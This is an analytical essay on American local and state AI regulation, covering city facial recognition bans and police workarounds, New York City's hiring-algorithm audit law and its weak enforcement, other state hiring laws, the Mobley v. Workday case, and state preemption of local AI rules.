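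After the ban took effect, San Francisco's police asked outside agencies for at least five facial recognition searches. They sent the requests to the police in neighbouring Daly City and to a regional intelligence centre that serves several police forces. The cases involved robberies, stabbings and an assault in 2020 and 2021. None of the searches produced a match. A police spokesman admitted that the requests broke the ordinance, but the department faced no consequences from the city.

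Austin police received the results of at least 13 searches from police in Leander, a suburb about 30 miles away that used Clearview. Austin officers explicitly asked for a search at least six times between May 2022 and January 2024. In at least seven other cases, Leander sent results without a clear request, though some accounts wrongly describe all 13 searches as requests. An Austin detective wrote to a Leander officer that the robbery unit had recommended him, so the practice went beyond one or two people. Some of the searches seem to have produced matches, and police later charged at least one of the men identified.

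Both counts are minimums, and the true numbers could be much higher, because officers rarely mention facial recognition in their reports and prosecutors in most places need not tell defendants about it. Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's former district attorney, described a workaround that would leave even less evidence. Police could send neighbouring forces a flyer with a suspect's picture and wait for someone to run a search unprompted. The San Francisco police called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory". But the regional centre had identified a suspect from one of their bulletins in 2020, though the police said that officers had already recognised him. The centre's director told The Markup that it runs a search whenever it receives a request for identification.

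City ordinances treat outside results differently, as the wording of several of them shows.

| City | May police ask another agency to search? | May police use a match they did not ask for? |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | No | Yes, if the receipt was unintentional and they log it |
| Boston | No | Yes, as evidence about a specific crime |
| Berkeley | No | Yes, as evidence about a specific crime |
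| Portland (city bureaus) | No | No, if they know where it came from |
| Austin | Only in imminent danger, with the city manager's approval | Only with the city manager's approval and a report to the council |
| Pittsburgh | The ban does not cover other governments' systems | Yes |

A council committee recommended the Berkeley wording (City of Berkeley, 2019). Boston added its restriction in an amendment that excluded evidence produced "by or at the request of" the city; the original draft had let police use any evidence relating to a specific crime (Boston City Council, *Report of Committee Chair*, 2020). Pittsburgh left its gap deliberately. Ricky Burgess, a councillor who voted for the ban under protest, told colleagues that the city was already using facial recognition through the state of Pennsylvania, and called the bill "window dressing".

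The Markup examined 17 bans in 2021. Officials in six of the cities said police could still get facial recognition information from others. Police in Madison, Wisconsin, said they could use matches from businesses, while police in Easthampton, Massachusetts, accepted matches only from other police forces. Northampton's police chief thought both sources were allowed. An ACLU lawyer disagreed, arguing that the city's ban made no exceptions and barred officers from even spending time on the technology.

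Closing the gap completely would be difficult and perhaps unwise. A detective who receives the name of a murder suspect can't forget it, and may not know that software produced it. A ban on requests is easier to defend because it requires officers only to control their own conduct. San Francisco and Austin both had such a rule, but officers broke it, so the main weakness there was enforcement.

The workaround also exposes people in Austin to errors that Leander's council has little reason to worry about. When a Leander officer runs a search for Austin, a false match may lead to the arrest of someone in Austin, where voters have no say over Leander's police.

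### Federal agents and immigration enforcement

Under the Supremacy Clause, local governments can't regulate how federal agencies do their work, and city ordinances mostly reflect this. Portland's rule on businesses excludes the US government by name. Austin's policy directs the city's airport to follow all federal requirements but avoid any optional use of facial recognition.

This limit matters more now than when the cities wrote their bans. In 2019 the ACLU of Northern California's *San Francisco Board of Supervisors Approves Historic Face Surveillance Ban* warned that government use of the technology would entangle people with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). In 2025 ICE began using an app called Mobile Fortify, which lets an agent point a phone at someone in the street and check their face against government photographs. Internal documents published that year by the news outlet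 404 Media show that the agency did not let people refuse a scan and planned to keep the pictures for 15 years, including those of US citizens. San Francisco's ban does not stop ICE agents from using the app in the city, though it bars city police from doing the same.

A city can refuse to run facial recognition searches for ICE, because the Supreme Court has held that Congress may not order local officials to carry out a federal programme. A city that keeps no face database of its own also has none to hand over. But ICE already has passport, visa and border photographs, so a local refusal may make little difference to what its agents can do.

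### Which bans have lasted

New Orleans was the fastest to reverse its facial recognition ban. It passed the ban in December 2020 and lifted it in July 2022, when murders were rising, so that police could request searches in violent crime cases. Police used facial recognition 13 times between October 2022 and July 2023, according to Biometric Update. Five searches found a possible identity, police judged two of those to be bad matches, and none led to an arrest.

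Police there also went beyond the looser rules. The 2022 ordinance allowed searches only for suspects in particular crimes, but police received live alerts from a private camera network that scanned passers-by for people on a watch list. The department announced in 2025 that it would suspend the alerts, shortly before The Washington Post reported on them. The Marshall Project (2025) wrote that supporters credited the cameras with a pronounced drop in crime. Crime was falling in many American cities at the time, so the drop is weak evidence that the cameras reduced crime.

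San Francisco has kept its ban but loosened the rules around it. In March 2024 voters approved Proposition E, which lets police try new surveillance technology for up to a year before they submit a policy to the Board of Supervisors. They can continue after that unless the Board votes to stop them. The measure also conditionally exempts police drones and public safety cameras from the surveillance chapter.

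SFist (2024) reported that Proposition E allows police to fly drones with facial recognition, but the San Francisco Administrative Code is less clear. The facial recognition ban is part of a chapter of the code, so if the whole chapter no longer applies to drones, neither does the ban. However, the ban begins with the words "Notwithstanding the provisions of this Chapter", which a court could read as overriding the drone exemption. The first reading seems slightly more natural, but a court would have to decide.

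Supervisors and city officials have since focused on the reporting rules. In October 2025 Supervisor Dorsey proposed changes to the surveillance law. *A move to undermine SF's law that controls police surveillance* (48 Hills, 2025) opposed them. The same month the San Francisco Controller's Office (2025) complained that the law did not let the city match oversight to the risk of each technology. The criticism is reasonable because a library's security camera needs less scrutiny than a police drone.

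In July 2026 the Board voted 7–4 for a 362-page bill that cut many of the city's reporting requirements, as Mission Local (2026) reported. One change reduced audits of surveillance technology from every year to every five years. Supervisor Jackie Fielder objected that frequent audits were crucial to civil liberties. The city's experience supports Fielder. Officers can break the ban by email, so it depends heavily on such reporting, and the public learned of the five forbidden searches from a surveillance report that the ordinance required the police to file. Departments still have to file those reports, but by 2025 the code required an "annual" report only every two years after the first.

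Austin has moved the other way. Its original ban was a line in Austin City Council's *Resolution No. 20200611-095* (2020), which also restricted tear gas, chokeholds and no-knock warrants. The ban was a "stated policy" that the city manager had to put into practice, and it gave residents no right to sue. In February 2026 the council considered its *Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology (TRUST) Act* (2026), a draft resolution directing staff to write a surveillance ordinance. The council passed the ordinance 10–0 on 23 April, according to the unofficial tracker Y'ALL, City Hall (2026).

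City Cast Austin described the act as banning tools that use facial recognition. The February draft called for a narrower ban, covering only facial recognition "inconsistent with City policy". Under that wording, the 2020 policy, including its exception for imminent danger, would still govern what police could do, and a later council could loosen the ban by changing the policy.

Few cities have banned facial recognition recently. Biometric Update counted roughly 18 city bans by the end of 2020, five more in 2021, and none in 2022 or 2023. Some cities now want the technology. In March 2026, Fresno City Council's *In Support of Criminal Facial Recognition Technology at City Hall* directed the city attorney to seek a court order. The Marshall Project reported that at least one city was considering giving private companies millions of jail booking photographs in exchange for free access to facial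 recognition. Portland's rule on businesses was still in force in January 2026. It had outlasted a proposed ten-year federal moratorium on state and local AI laws, which the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1 (Hung, *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, 2026).

### State limits and Detroit's settlement

State bans have been no more durable than city bans. In 2021 Virginia barred local police from using facial recognition without specific authorisation from the legislature, which authorised it for a list of purposes the next year. California banned the software in police body cameras from 2020 but let the ban expire at the start of 2023. Vermont still had a ban when MacMillan wrote in 2024, though it had added an exception for investigations of child sexual exploitation.

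More states have allowed police to use facial recognition under conditions.

| State | Year passed | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | 2020 | A court order, except in emergencies. The state police, the motor vehicle registry or the FBI must run the search |
| Maine | 2021 | Probable cause that the person committed a serious crime. The FBI or the state's motor vehicle bureau must run the search |
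| Virginia | 2022 | Listed purposes only, with software that scored at least 98% in a federal accuracy test |
| Montana | 2023 | A warrant to search for a suspect in a serious crime |
| Maryland | 2024 | Listed crimes only. A match cannot be the sole basis for an arrest |

The Massachusetts and Maine laws, unlike any city's, prevent a police force from asking a more willing neighbour to run a search on its own software, because every search in the state must go through a few agencies. A similar law in Texas would have bound both Austin and Leander. The Massachusetts law sets a minimum, so Boston could keep its stricter ban. Limiting facial recognition to serious crimes is also common outside the United States, and the European Union does so for live use by police in public places.

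Detroit's rules came out of a lawsuit. In January 2020 its police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in front of his family on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Facial recognition software had matched his old driving licence photograph to a blurry security video. Police then put his picture in a photo line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had only seen the video, and who picked him. The line-up added almost no independent evidence, because the software had already selected Williams for his resemblance to the man in the video.

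In June 2024 the city agreed to pay Williams $300,000 and change its procedures. Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based only on a facial recognition match, or on a match followed directly by a photo line-up. They must first find independent evidence, such as phone location records, that connects the person to the crime. They must also review cases since 2017 in which they used facial recognition to get an arrest warrant. San Francisco's ordinance is much stricter, but Detroit's agreement is harder to ignore because a federal court can enforce it for four years.

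### Wrongful arrests, accuracy and crime

By May 2024, police use of facial recognition had contributed to the wrongful arrest of at least seven Americans, six of them Black, according to the lawsuits that MacMillan reviewed. Three of the six were arrested in Michigan. More cases have emerged since. In April 2025, New York police arrested a man who was eight inches taller and about 70 pounds heavier than the suspect the victim had described.

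These numbers are small compared with the many thousands of searches that police run. But they include only people who learned how the police had found them, and most defendants never do. Nobody can calculate an error rate for the practice as a whole without knowing how many searches lead to an arrest and how many of those arrested were innocent.

In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, tested 189 facial recognition algorithms on about 18 million photographs. Many were 10 to 100 times more likely to confuse two different people from some demographic groups than from others. In American police photographs, false matches were most common for Native Americans, and more common for Black and Asian people than for white people. But the differences varied greatly between algorithms, and some of the most accurate ones showed hardly any when searching a database.

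The software has improved since then. In NIST's later tests, the leading algorithms find the right person more than 99% of the time when the photographs are good and the person is in the database. Portland's code states that the technology has improved but that wide differences between vendors remain. Racial bias is therefore a weaker reason to ban the best products than it was in 2019. The argument that people should be able to walk down a street without the government identifying them doesn't depend on errors, and it becomes stronger as the software improves.

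Software that is highly accurate in tests can still produce false leads, because a search makes so many comparisons. Suppose the software wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons, and the police search ten million photographs. If the culprit is not in the database, they should expect about ten matches, all to innocent people. These people will all look like the culprit, so an officer or a witness may find one of the matches convincing. A blurry image of the culprit makes the problem worse. Better software reduces it, but checking alibis and physical evidence would have prevented many of the known wrongful arrests.

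The best evidence for the benefits comes from Johnson and colleagues' *Police Facial Recognition Applications and Violent Crime Control in U.S. Cities* (2024), which covers 268 cities from 1997 to 2020. Because police departments adopted the technology in different years, the study compares the change in violent crime after a city adopted it with the change over the same period in cities that had not. This removes the effects of fixed differences between cities and of trends that affected all of them equally. Adoption was associated with lower rates of violent felonies and murder, especially among early adopters. The study found no sign that adoption widened racial gaps in arrests for violent felonies.

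The study is a serious argument against bans, but not a conclusive one. Cities choose when to adopt facial recognition, and a police chief who buys it may hire analysts and install cameras in the same year. The method would then attribute their effect to the software. The study measures only whether a department had the technology, so a department that ran two searches a year counts the same as one that ran thousands. The data end in 2020, so they include very little about what happens when a city gives the technology up. Arrest rates by race also don't measure how many of the people arrested were innocent.

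The evidence favours strict conditions over either a ban or unrestricted use, at least for searches about a specific serious crime. Rules like Detroit's address how wrongful arrests happen and keep whatever benefit the searches have for solving murders. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argued in 2019 that good oversight could make police use appropriate. Police in San Francisco, Austin and New Orleans broke or evaded the rules they had, which is a reason to doubt this. Live scanning of crowds is harder to justify, because it searches everyone who passes and nobody has shown comparable benefits.

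### Who bears the harm

San Francisco's supervisors cited both concentrated and diffuse harms when they voted. They warned in their findings that surveillance may threaten "the privacy of all of us", and that governments have used it to oppress some communities more than others. Portland's code also mentions false matches of women and people of colour, along with the privacy of residents in general.

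A wrongful arrest is devastating, but people can't organize against it beforehand as its future victims, because they don't know that the software will misidentify them. Taxi drivers who know they will lose income can form a union and lobby. When a council votes, the risk of wrongful arrest is spread over everyone who resembles somebody in a police video, and is higher for Black residents. The harm becomes concentrated only after the arrest, when it is too late for the victim to influence the vote.

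Civil rights groups partly solved this problem by organising on behalf of people who could not identify themselves. The ACLU campaigned in several cities, and the Austin Justice Coalition had sought police reforms for years before the protests of 2020 made them possible. Their success counts against the idea that cities act mainly on concentrated harms such as lost jobs, because the Black population of a large city is not a small group and the supervisors' concern about constant monitoring applied to everybody. One could still argue that the harm was concentrated in heavily policed neighbourhoods, which the council in Portland, Maine, mentioned in its own ban.

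The bans also seem to show councils defying an organised local group, their own police. Boston's ban is weaker evidence of this than it appears, because it took almost nothing away from the police. The police commissioner told the council that the department did not use facial recognition because it was unreliable, and the department's main request was to keep using video software with the face-matching feature switched off.

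If governments mainly weigh effects inside their own borders, cities and states should disagree less about facial recognition than about driverless taxis, because most crimes and arrests in a city affect people who live or work there. This is roughly what happened in California. The state did not try to override San Francisco's ban, and it briefly banned the software in police body cameras. The city and the state also had less to disagree about, because a ban on a city's own police takes nothing away from the state.

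New Orleans banned facial recognition and then allowed it within two years. Murders had risen, and the council gave more weight to catching the people responsible. The city's powers and the groups most at risk of a false match had not changed, so the level of government cannot explain the reversal.

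## Hiring algorithm laws in New York City and the states

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to arrange a yearly bias audit of some kinds of hiring software, and the city has enforced it since July 2023. Unlike a ban on police facial recognition, which binds a city's own staff, this law binds private companies, and the city depends on them to disclose that they use the software. The harm is also hard to detect, because rejected applicants get the same email whether software or a recruiter rejected them, and they are unlikely to learn the reason.

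### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers any "automated employment decision tool", meaning software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. Typical tools scan CVs or score candidates. The council left it to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) to define "substantially assist". The trade news site CIO Dive reported that the agency proposed a rule in September 2022, revised it that December and held another hearing in January 2023 before finishing it.

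The final rule is much narrower than the phrase suggests. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion from another source, such as a manager's opinion.

If a company bases its decisions 40% on a software score, 35% on an interview and 25% on references, the law covers the software. The law no longer covers it if the company cuts the score's weight to 30% and raises the interview's to 45%, or if it weighs all three equally. Few employers write their weights down, so many can describe their hiring in a way that exempts them. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, advises that a company can properly treat itself as not covered if its managers play the predominant role in decisions.

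If the law applies to a tool, an independent auditor must have audited it within the past year. The audit covers sex and race or ethnicity, separately and in combination, but not age or disability. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website.

The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool, and list the qualifications and characteristics that the tool will assess. The law firm DLA Piper's guide *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a right to "opt out", which overstates what candidates get. They can ask for a different process, but the employer only has to provide one if another law, such as a disability law, requires it.

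Penalties run up to $1,500 per violation per day. A violation that lasted all year could cost up to $547,500, the theoretical maximum given in *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law. Applicants can't sue under the law.

### Calculating an impact ratio

The main figure in a bias audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most selected group. If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 28 of 100 women, the ratio for women is

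0.28 / 0.40 = 0.70

Under the four-fifths rule, a federal guideline from 1978, a ratio below 0.80 is a sign of possible discrimination. The tool in this example would have needed to select 32 women to reach 0.80.

Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish the 0.70 ratio but sets no passing score. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.30 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

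A low ratio can also arise by chance. With 100 men and 100 women, a gap of this size would occur about 7% of the time even if the tool had no tendency to favour either sex. With 1,000 of each and the same selection rates, chance alone would be very unlikely to produce it.

The requirement to report results by sex and race combined is one of the law's better features. Suppose a tool selects 50% of white men and Black women but 30% of white women and Black men, with equal numbers in each group. Men and women then have the same selection rate, 40%, and so do Black and white applicants. Only the combined figures show that white women and Black men are selected at 0.60 times the rate of the other two groups.

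Tools that score people instead of selecting them get a cruder test. The auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the overall median, then compares the shares. If 250 of 500 men and 250 of 500 women score in the top half, the ratio between the groups is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 50 people, and 45 of them are men, women get interviews at a ninth of the men's rate.

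### Most employers published nothing

The best-known evidence on the law comes from *Null Compliance*, by Wright, Muenster and colleagues. About five months after enforcement began, 155 students acting as job seekers searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers. They found audits for 18 employers (about 5%) and notices for 13 (about 3%). These groups may overlap, because one employer can post both.

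Other counts differ from these because they measure different things. In September 2023, after two months of enforcement, Fleischer-Black reported in *NYC AI Audit Law* that five companies had public results. Gerchick et al. (2025) collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports, since one report can cover several tools. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, or roughly ten companies.

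The low numbers don't prove that most employers broke the law. Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for finding nothing. An employer may not use such a tool, may not know about the law, or may consider its tool out of scope. It may still be looking for an auditor, or may have withheld its audit results because of the legal risk. It may have sent its notice by email, which is allowed, or posted the documents on a page that is hard to find. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because some of these are violations and some aren't, and an outsider can't tell which applies.

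Compliance with the audit rule could have been anywhere from under 5%, if all 391 employers used a covered tool, to 100%, if only the 18 with audits did. The public record doesn't narrow that range much.

Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.80. The tools may treat groups that equally, but an employer whose tool scored 0.60 has good reasons to drop the tool, reclassify it or hide the audit. Publishing a bad ratio gives a rejected applicant evidence for a lawsuit, and a discrimination case can cost far more than the city's fines. The published ratios are therefore probably higher than those in a typical audit.

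For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved in the new audits. Auditors had trouble getting the data they needed, and people disagreed about which tools the law covered and who counted as an independent auditor. The researchers also found that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool. Sixteen interviews can't establish how common these problems were, and two of the researchers also worked on *Null Compliance*, so the studies aren't fully independent. But the studies used quite different methods and reached the same conclusion, that the definition was at fault.

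The law also affected some employers that published nothing. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) describes companies that stopped using the tools even though the city wasn't enforcing the law. No law requires bias audits of the recruiters who replaced the software, and whether the change helped applicants depends on how fair those recruiters were.

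### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called DCWP's first two years of enforcement "ineffective".

DCWP had checked 32 companies that had published bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the public posting. One company may account for several of them, and nobody has fully investigated them. DCWP hadn't looked for employers that used a covered tool but published no audit, and the worst violations are probably among those employers.

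The agency relied on complaints instead, and it received two in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an article on a technology vendor's website. The Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to the city's 311 helpline, and only three reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. Twelve calls is a small sample, but it is enough to show that the number of complaints is a poor measure of how many violations there were. To complain, an applicant has to suspect that software was involved, know that the law exists, and get through the helpline to DCWP.

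Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller found that the agency could do so and rarely did. DCWP said in its defence that it lacked resources and saw no evidence of widespread violations. The second reason isn't very convincing, because the agency had hardly looked for violations.

DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the city's technology office, check that companies renew their audits every year, and ask for demonstrations of the tools. But it refused to study why it received so few complaints, to look for violations that no one had complained about, or to investigate all 17 potential violations.

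Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, became DCWP commissioner in early 2026. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), written by the law firm WilmerHale for its clients, reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has expanded the agency's budget and staff and that it has a new division for research and data analysis. The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before DCWP contacts them. Levine has also set out a strategy of enforcing existing laws against AI companies, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how automated hiring tools affect employees. A better-staffed agency could do the searching that it declined to do in 2025, but the same investigators are also needed for pricing and subscription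 cases.

### Illinois, California and Colorado

Illinois amended its Human Rights Act to cover AI in employment from 1 January 2026. The amendments prohibit discriminatory uses of AI and require employers to give notice that they use it (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). A discriminatory effect is enough to break the law, even if the employer didn't intend it. Employers also can't use postcodes as a stand-in for race or another protected trait. Illinois doesn't require an audit or publication, so the public learns less about each tool than New York City's law was meant to reveal. But a rejected applicant can file a charge with the state's human rights department and then go to court.

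California regulates hiring algorithms through its existing civil rights law. Regulations that took effect in October 2025 make clear that the state's ban on employment discrimination applies to automated decisions, and they require employers to keep the relevant records for four years. A vendor that screens applicants for an employer can count as the employer's agent. The regulations also let courts consider whether an employer tested its software for bias and how it responded to the results, so an audit can help an employer defend itself. New York City employers must publish their audits even when the results are unfavorable, which may be one reason so few have appeared.

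In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad American statute on AI in important decisions, including hiring. It required businesses to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it despite "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). Legislators then delayed its start from February to June 2026. In April a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026).

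The legislature replaced the act two weeks later, while Colorado faced federal pressure and a lawsuit from Elon Musk's company xAI. The new bill passed eleven days after it was introduced. The Senate approved it 34–1 and the House 57–6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), and Polis signed it on 14 May. The new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) cautions that xAI's lawsuit could still delay it.

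The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) mostly requires disclosure. A vendor must tell employers what its tool is for, what kinds of data it was trained on and where it shouldn't be used. An employer must tell applicants that it uses the tool. An employer that rejects an applicant has 30 days to explain in plain language how the tool contributed to the decision. The applicant can then correct wrong personal data and ask for a human review, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

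Colorado defines a covered tool far more broadly than New York City does. A tool's output only has to be a more than trivial factor that affects the result, for instance by ranking or scoring people. Colorado's law would cover the software that counted for 30% in the earlier example, but the city's law would not.

Enforcement is the weak part of the new act. Only the attorney general can bring a case, and until 2030 the office must first give a company 60 days to fix a violation, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year. It assumed that one employee working two days a week could cover hiring, lending, housing, insurance, education, health care and public benefits across the state.

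A Connecticut law that took effect in October 2026 stops employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, calls it the strictest such provision in the country. Colorado's new act has nearly the same rule.

### National discrimination law and Mobley v. Workday

Congress has passed no law on hiring software, but its older discrimination laws apply. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers race and sex, among other traits. Separate laws cover disability and age, for people 40 and over. An applicant can argue that an employer discriminated on purpose, or that a seemingly neutral practice had a disparate impact, meaning it shut out one group much more than others.

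In a disparate impact case under Title VII, the applicant first shows the disparity, often with selection rates like those in a bias audit. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. If the employer does so, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt a less discriminatory alternative. Most claims about software are likely to take this form, because a program trained on past hiring decisions can favor men without anyone intending it.

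The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces these laws. In 2023 it settled its first case over automated hiring, against a tutoring company whose software rejected every applicant over a certain age. The case was easy because the age limit was written into the program. The commission had also published guidance on how disability and disparate impact law applied to hiring software, but it removed this guidance from its website in January 2025, soon after President Trump returned to office. In April 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to make disparate impact a low priority, and the EEOC later moved to close its open disparate impact charges.

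Applicants could still sue under the same statutes, but they lost an agency that could investigate on their behalf, and few people can get an employer's selection data on their own.

The most important private case is *Mobley v. Workday*. In 2023, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday, which makes hiring software, rather than the employers that use it. He had applied for more than 100 jobs through the software and was rejected every time. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

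Judge Rita Lin ruled in 2024 that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if its software did work that employers would otherwise do, such as rejecting applicants. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a group. Sellers (2026) reported in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that the court again refused to dismiss claims against the company in June 2026.

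More than 15,000 people have joined a lawsuit against Workday over AI hiring, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the group, so that each person would have to sue alone. It also opposed a request for nationwide classes on race, sex, age and disability, which it estimates would include millions of applicants. Workday says it only supplies software and didn't decide whom to hire or reject. It argues that the disputed features came from two companies, that each customer switches them on and sets them up separately, and that there is no evidence its AI scored the people in the group. No court has found that the software discriminated against anyone. A hearing is due on 9 March 2027.

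Workday's argument raises the same difficulty as Local Law 144, because applicants can't easily show that a particular tool judged them. In a lawsuit, though, a judge can order a company to hand over its records. The largest group in the Workday case is suing over age discrimination, which the city's audits don't measure.

### Who carries the duty and who can sue

| Law | Who carries the duty | Who can sue | Who enforces it |
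|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies | The city only | DCWP, with more staff since 2026 |
| Illinois | Employers | The state and applicants | Department of Human Rights |
| California | Employers, and vendors that act as their agents | The state and applicants | Civil Rights Department |
| Colorado, from 2027 | Employers and vendors | The attorney general only, though applicants keep their older discrimination claims | Attorney general, with 0.4 of an extra post |
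| National | Employers, and possibly vendors as their agents | The EEOC and applicants | EEOC, which has largely dropped disparate impact |

New York City and Colorado wrote new laws covering hiring algorithms, and each left enforcement to a single public office. Illinois, California and the national courts extended older discrimination laws, which already let people sue. The approach therefore doesn't change steadily from city to state to national level. The level of government also doesn't determine whether the duty falls on vendors or employers, since Illinois puts it on employers, as the city does.

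Whether a law covers employers or vendors matters because most employers lease their tools. An employer and its auditor may never see the training data or the model, while the vendor has both and could fix a fault for every customer at once. But the employer decides how much weight a score gets, so a law that covered only vendors would miss employers that misuse a reasonable product. Colorado sensibly gives each the duties it can carry out, and in a discrimination case it divides liability between them according to fault.

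### Why a city moved first

Illinois regulated hiring software before New York City did. Its 2019 law required employers to explain any AI they used to analyse video interviews and to get the applicant's consent. New York City later became the first government to require bias audits of commercial hiring software.

New York City's hiring algorithm law counts against the idea that local governments focus on concentrated harms, because the harm from biased screening is spread across many job applicants. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) says that states and cities are acting because there is no broad national law. That explains why a lower level of government acted, but not why a city did.

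Local history also helps explain why New York City regulated hiring algorithms. Since 2017 the city had been trying, with little success, to make its own agencies' algorithms more transparent. In early 2020 Laurie Cumbo, a council member, turned the effort towards private employers. Cumbo was what James Q. Wilson called a policy entrepreneur, acting on behalf of job applicants who had no organisation of their own. The city was already familiar with the subject because it had a human rights commission and a long record of its own discrimination law.

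Pymetrics, a New York company that sold hiring tests, supported the city's bill. It had already put its tests through an outside audit, so a compulsory audit would burden its competitors more. Some civil rights groups opposed the final version because they thought it would give biased tools a stamp of approval. The law required little of employers, who could keep using any tool whatever its score. Susan Rose-Ackerman argued that politicians avoid experiments that might fail. This law was a fairly safe experiment because it set no passing score.

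### Whether the level or the design is to blame

Most of the weaknesses in Local Law 144 result from choices the city could have made differently. It could have covered any tool that affects a decision, as Colorado has. It could have required every large employer to file a short statement saying whether it uses such a tool, so that failing to file would have been a violation. It could also have set up a public register of audits and let applicants sue, as they can under the city's human rights law.

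States have made some of the same choices. Colorado has ruled out private lawsuits under its new act and funded two days of work a week. If New York State had passed Local Law 144 word for word, most employers could have avoided it in the same way. Fisher Phillips describes bills in the state legislature that would close the human decision loophole and let applicants sue employers, developers and vendors, so these bills too would mainly improve the law's design.

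Wright and colleagues argue that New York City has power over employers within its borders but not over developers based elsewhere. The council seems to have been willing to test this limit, because its original 2020 bill would have banned the sale of unaudited tools in the city. A ban that treated local and outside vendors alike might well have survived a legal challenge, but the final law made employers responsible instead, so the question was never tested.

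National law also handicaps the city's law, because the city orders employers to publish figures that could help someone sue them under Title VII and has no power to protect them from such suits. Only Congress could reliably protect employers that publish an honest audit and then fix the tool. Even so, an employer deciding whether to hide a bad result would also consider its chance of getting caught, which DCWP kept very low for two years.

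Results from the states would allow a better comparison, but there are hardly any yet because Illinois's rules are less than a year old and Colorado's haven't taken effect. From January 2028, Colorado's attorney general must report each year how many cases the office has brought, how many companies it gave time to fix a violation, and how many of those companies failed to fix it.

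## How higher levels of government override lower ones on AI

New York City can enforce its hiring law only as long as New York State and Congress leave it in place. State legislatures can usually overrule their cities easily, but Congress has tried several times since 2025 to override AI laws in general, and those attempts have failed or stalled. President Trump has tried to do something similar through national agencies and the courts, which have much weaker powers.

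### State limits on local AI rules

By late April 2026, legislators in nine states had proposed at least twelve bills that would limit what local governments can do about AI, according to the Local Solutions Support Center's *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* (2026). The center (LSSC) campaigns against what it calls "abusive preemption". Two of the bills, in Arizona and New Hampshire, were advancing, four had failed, and six were pending.

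The number is small partly because states tend to override cities one technology at a time, as many have with driverless taxis. A city is therefore more likely to lose its power over a particular AI system through a law on cars or policing than through a general law on AI.

Five of the twelve bills would create a "right to compute", which supporters describe as a right to develop and use AI tools without the government's permission. Most of the five follow a model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative organisation that drafts bills for state legislators. Montana passed the first such law in 2025. The law requires a government that restricts the lawful private use of computing to show that the restriction is necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest.

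This test closely resembles strict scrutiny, which courts apply to laws that classify people by race or restrict speech because of its content. Governments often fail strict scrutiny, whereas an ordinary business regulation survives a constitutional challenge if the government had any rational reason for it. Most of the bills also define "government action" broadly enough to cover fees, conditions and tests as well as ordinances.

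Portland's proposed charge per mile on driverless taxis would be a fee of this kind. Under a right to compute law, the city might have to prove that congestion was a compelling problem and that no milder measure would work. San Francisco lost its case against Waymo's permit largely because it had the burden of proof. A smaller city might drop a rule rather than pay to defend it. The test would probably not affect San Francisco's ban on facial recognition by its own departments, because that ban doesn't restrict private use.

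In principle, the test can bind the state as well, but a legislature can write an exception into its next statute, which a city cannot do. One of the New Hampshire proposals, among the four that failed, would have restrained the legislature too by putting the right in the state constitution.

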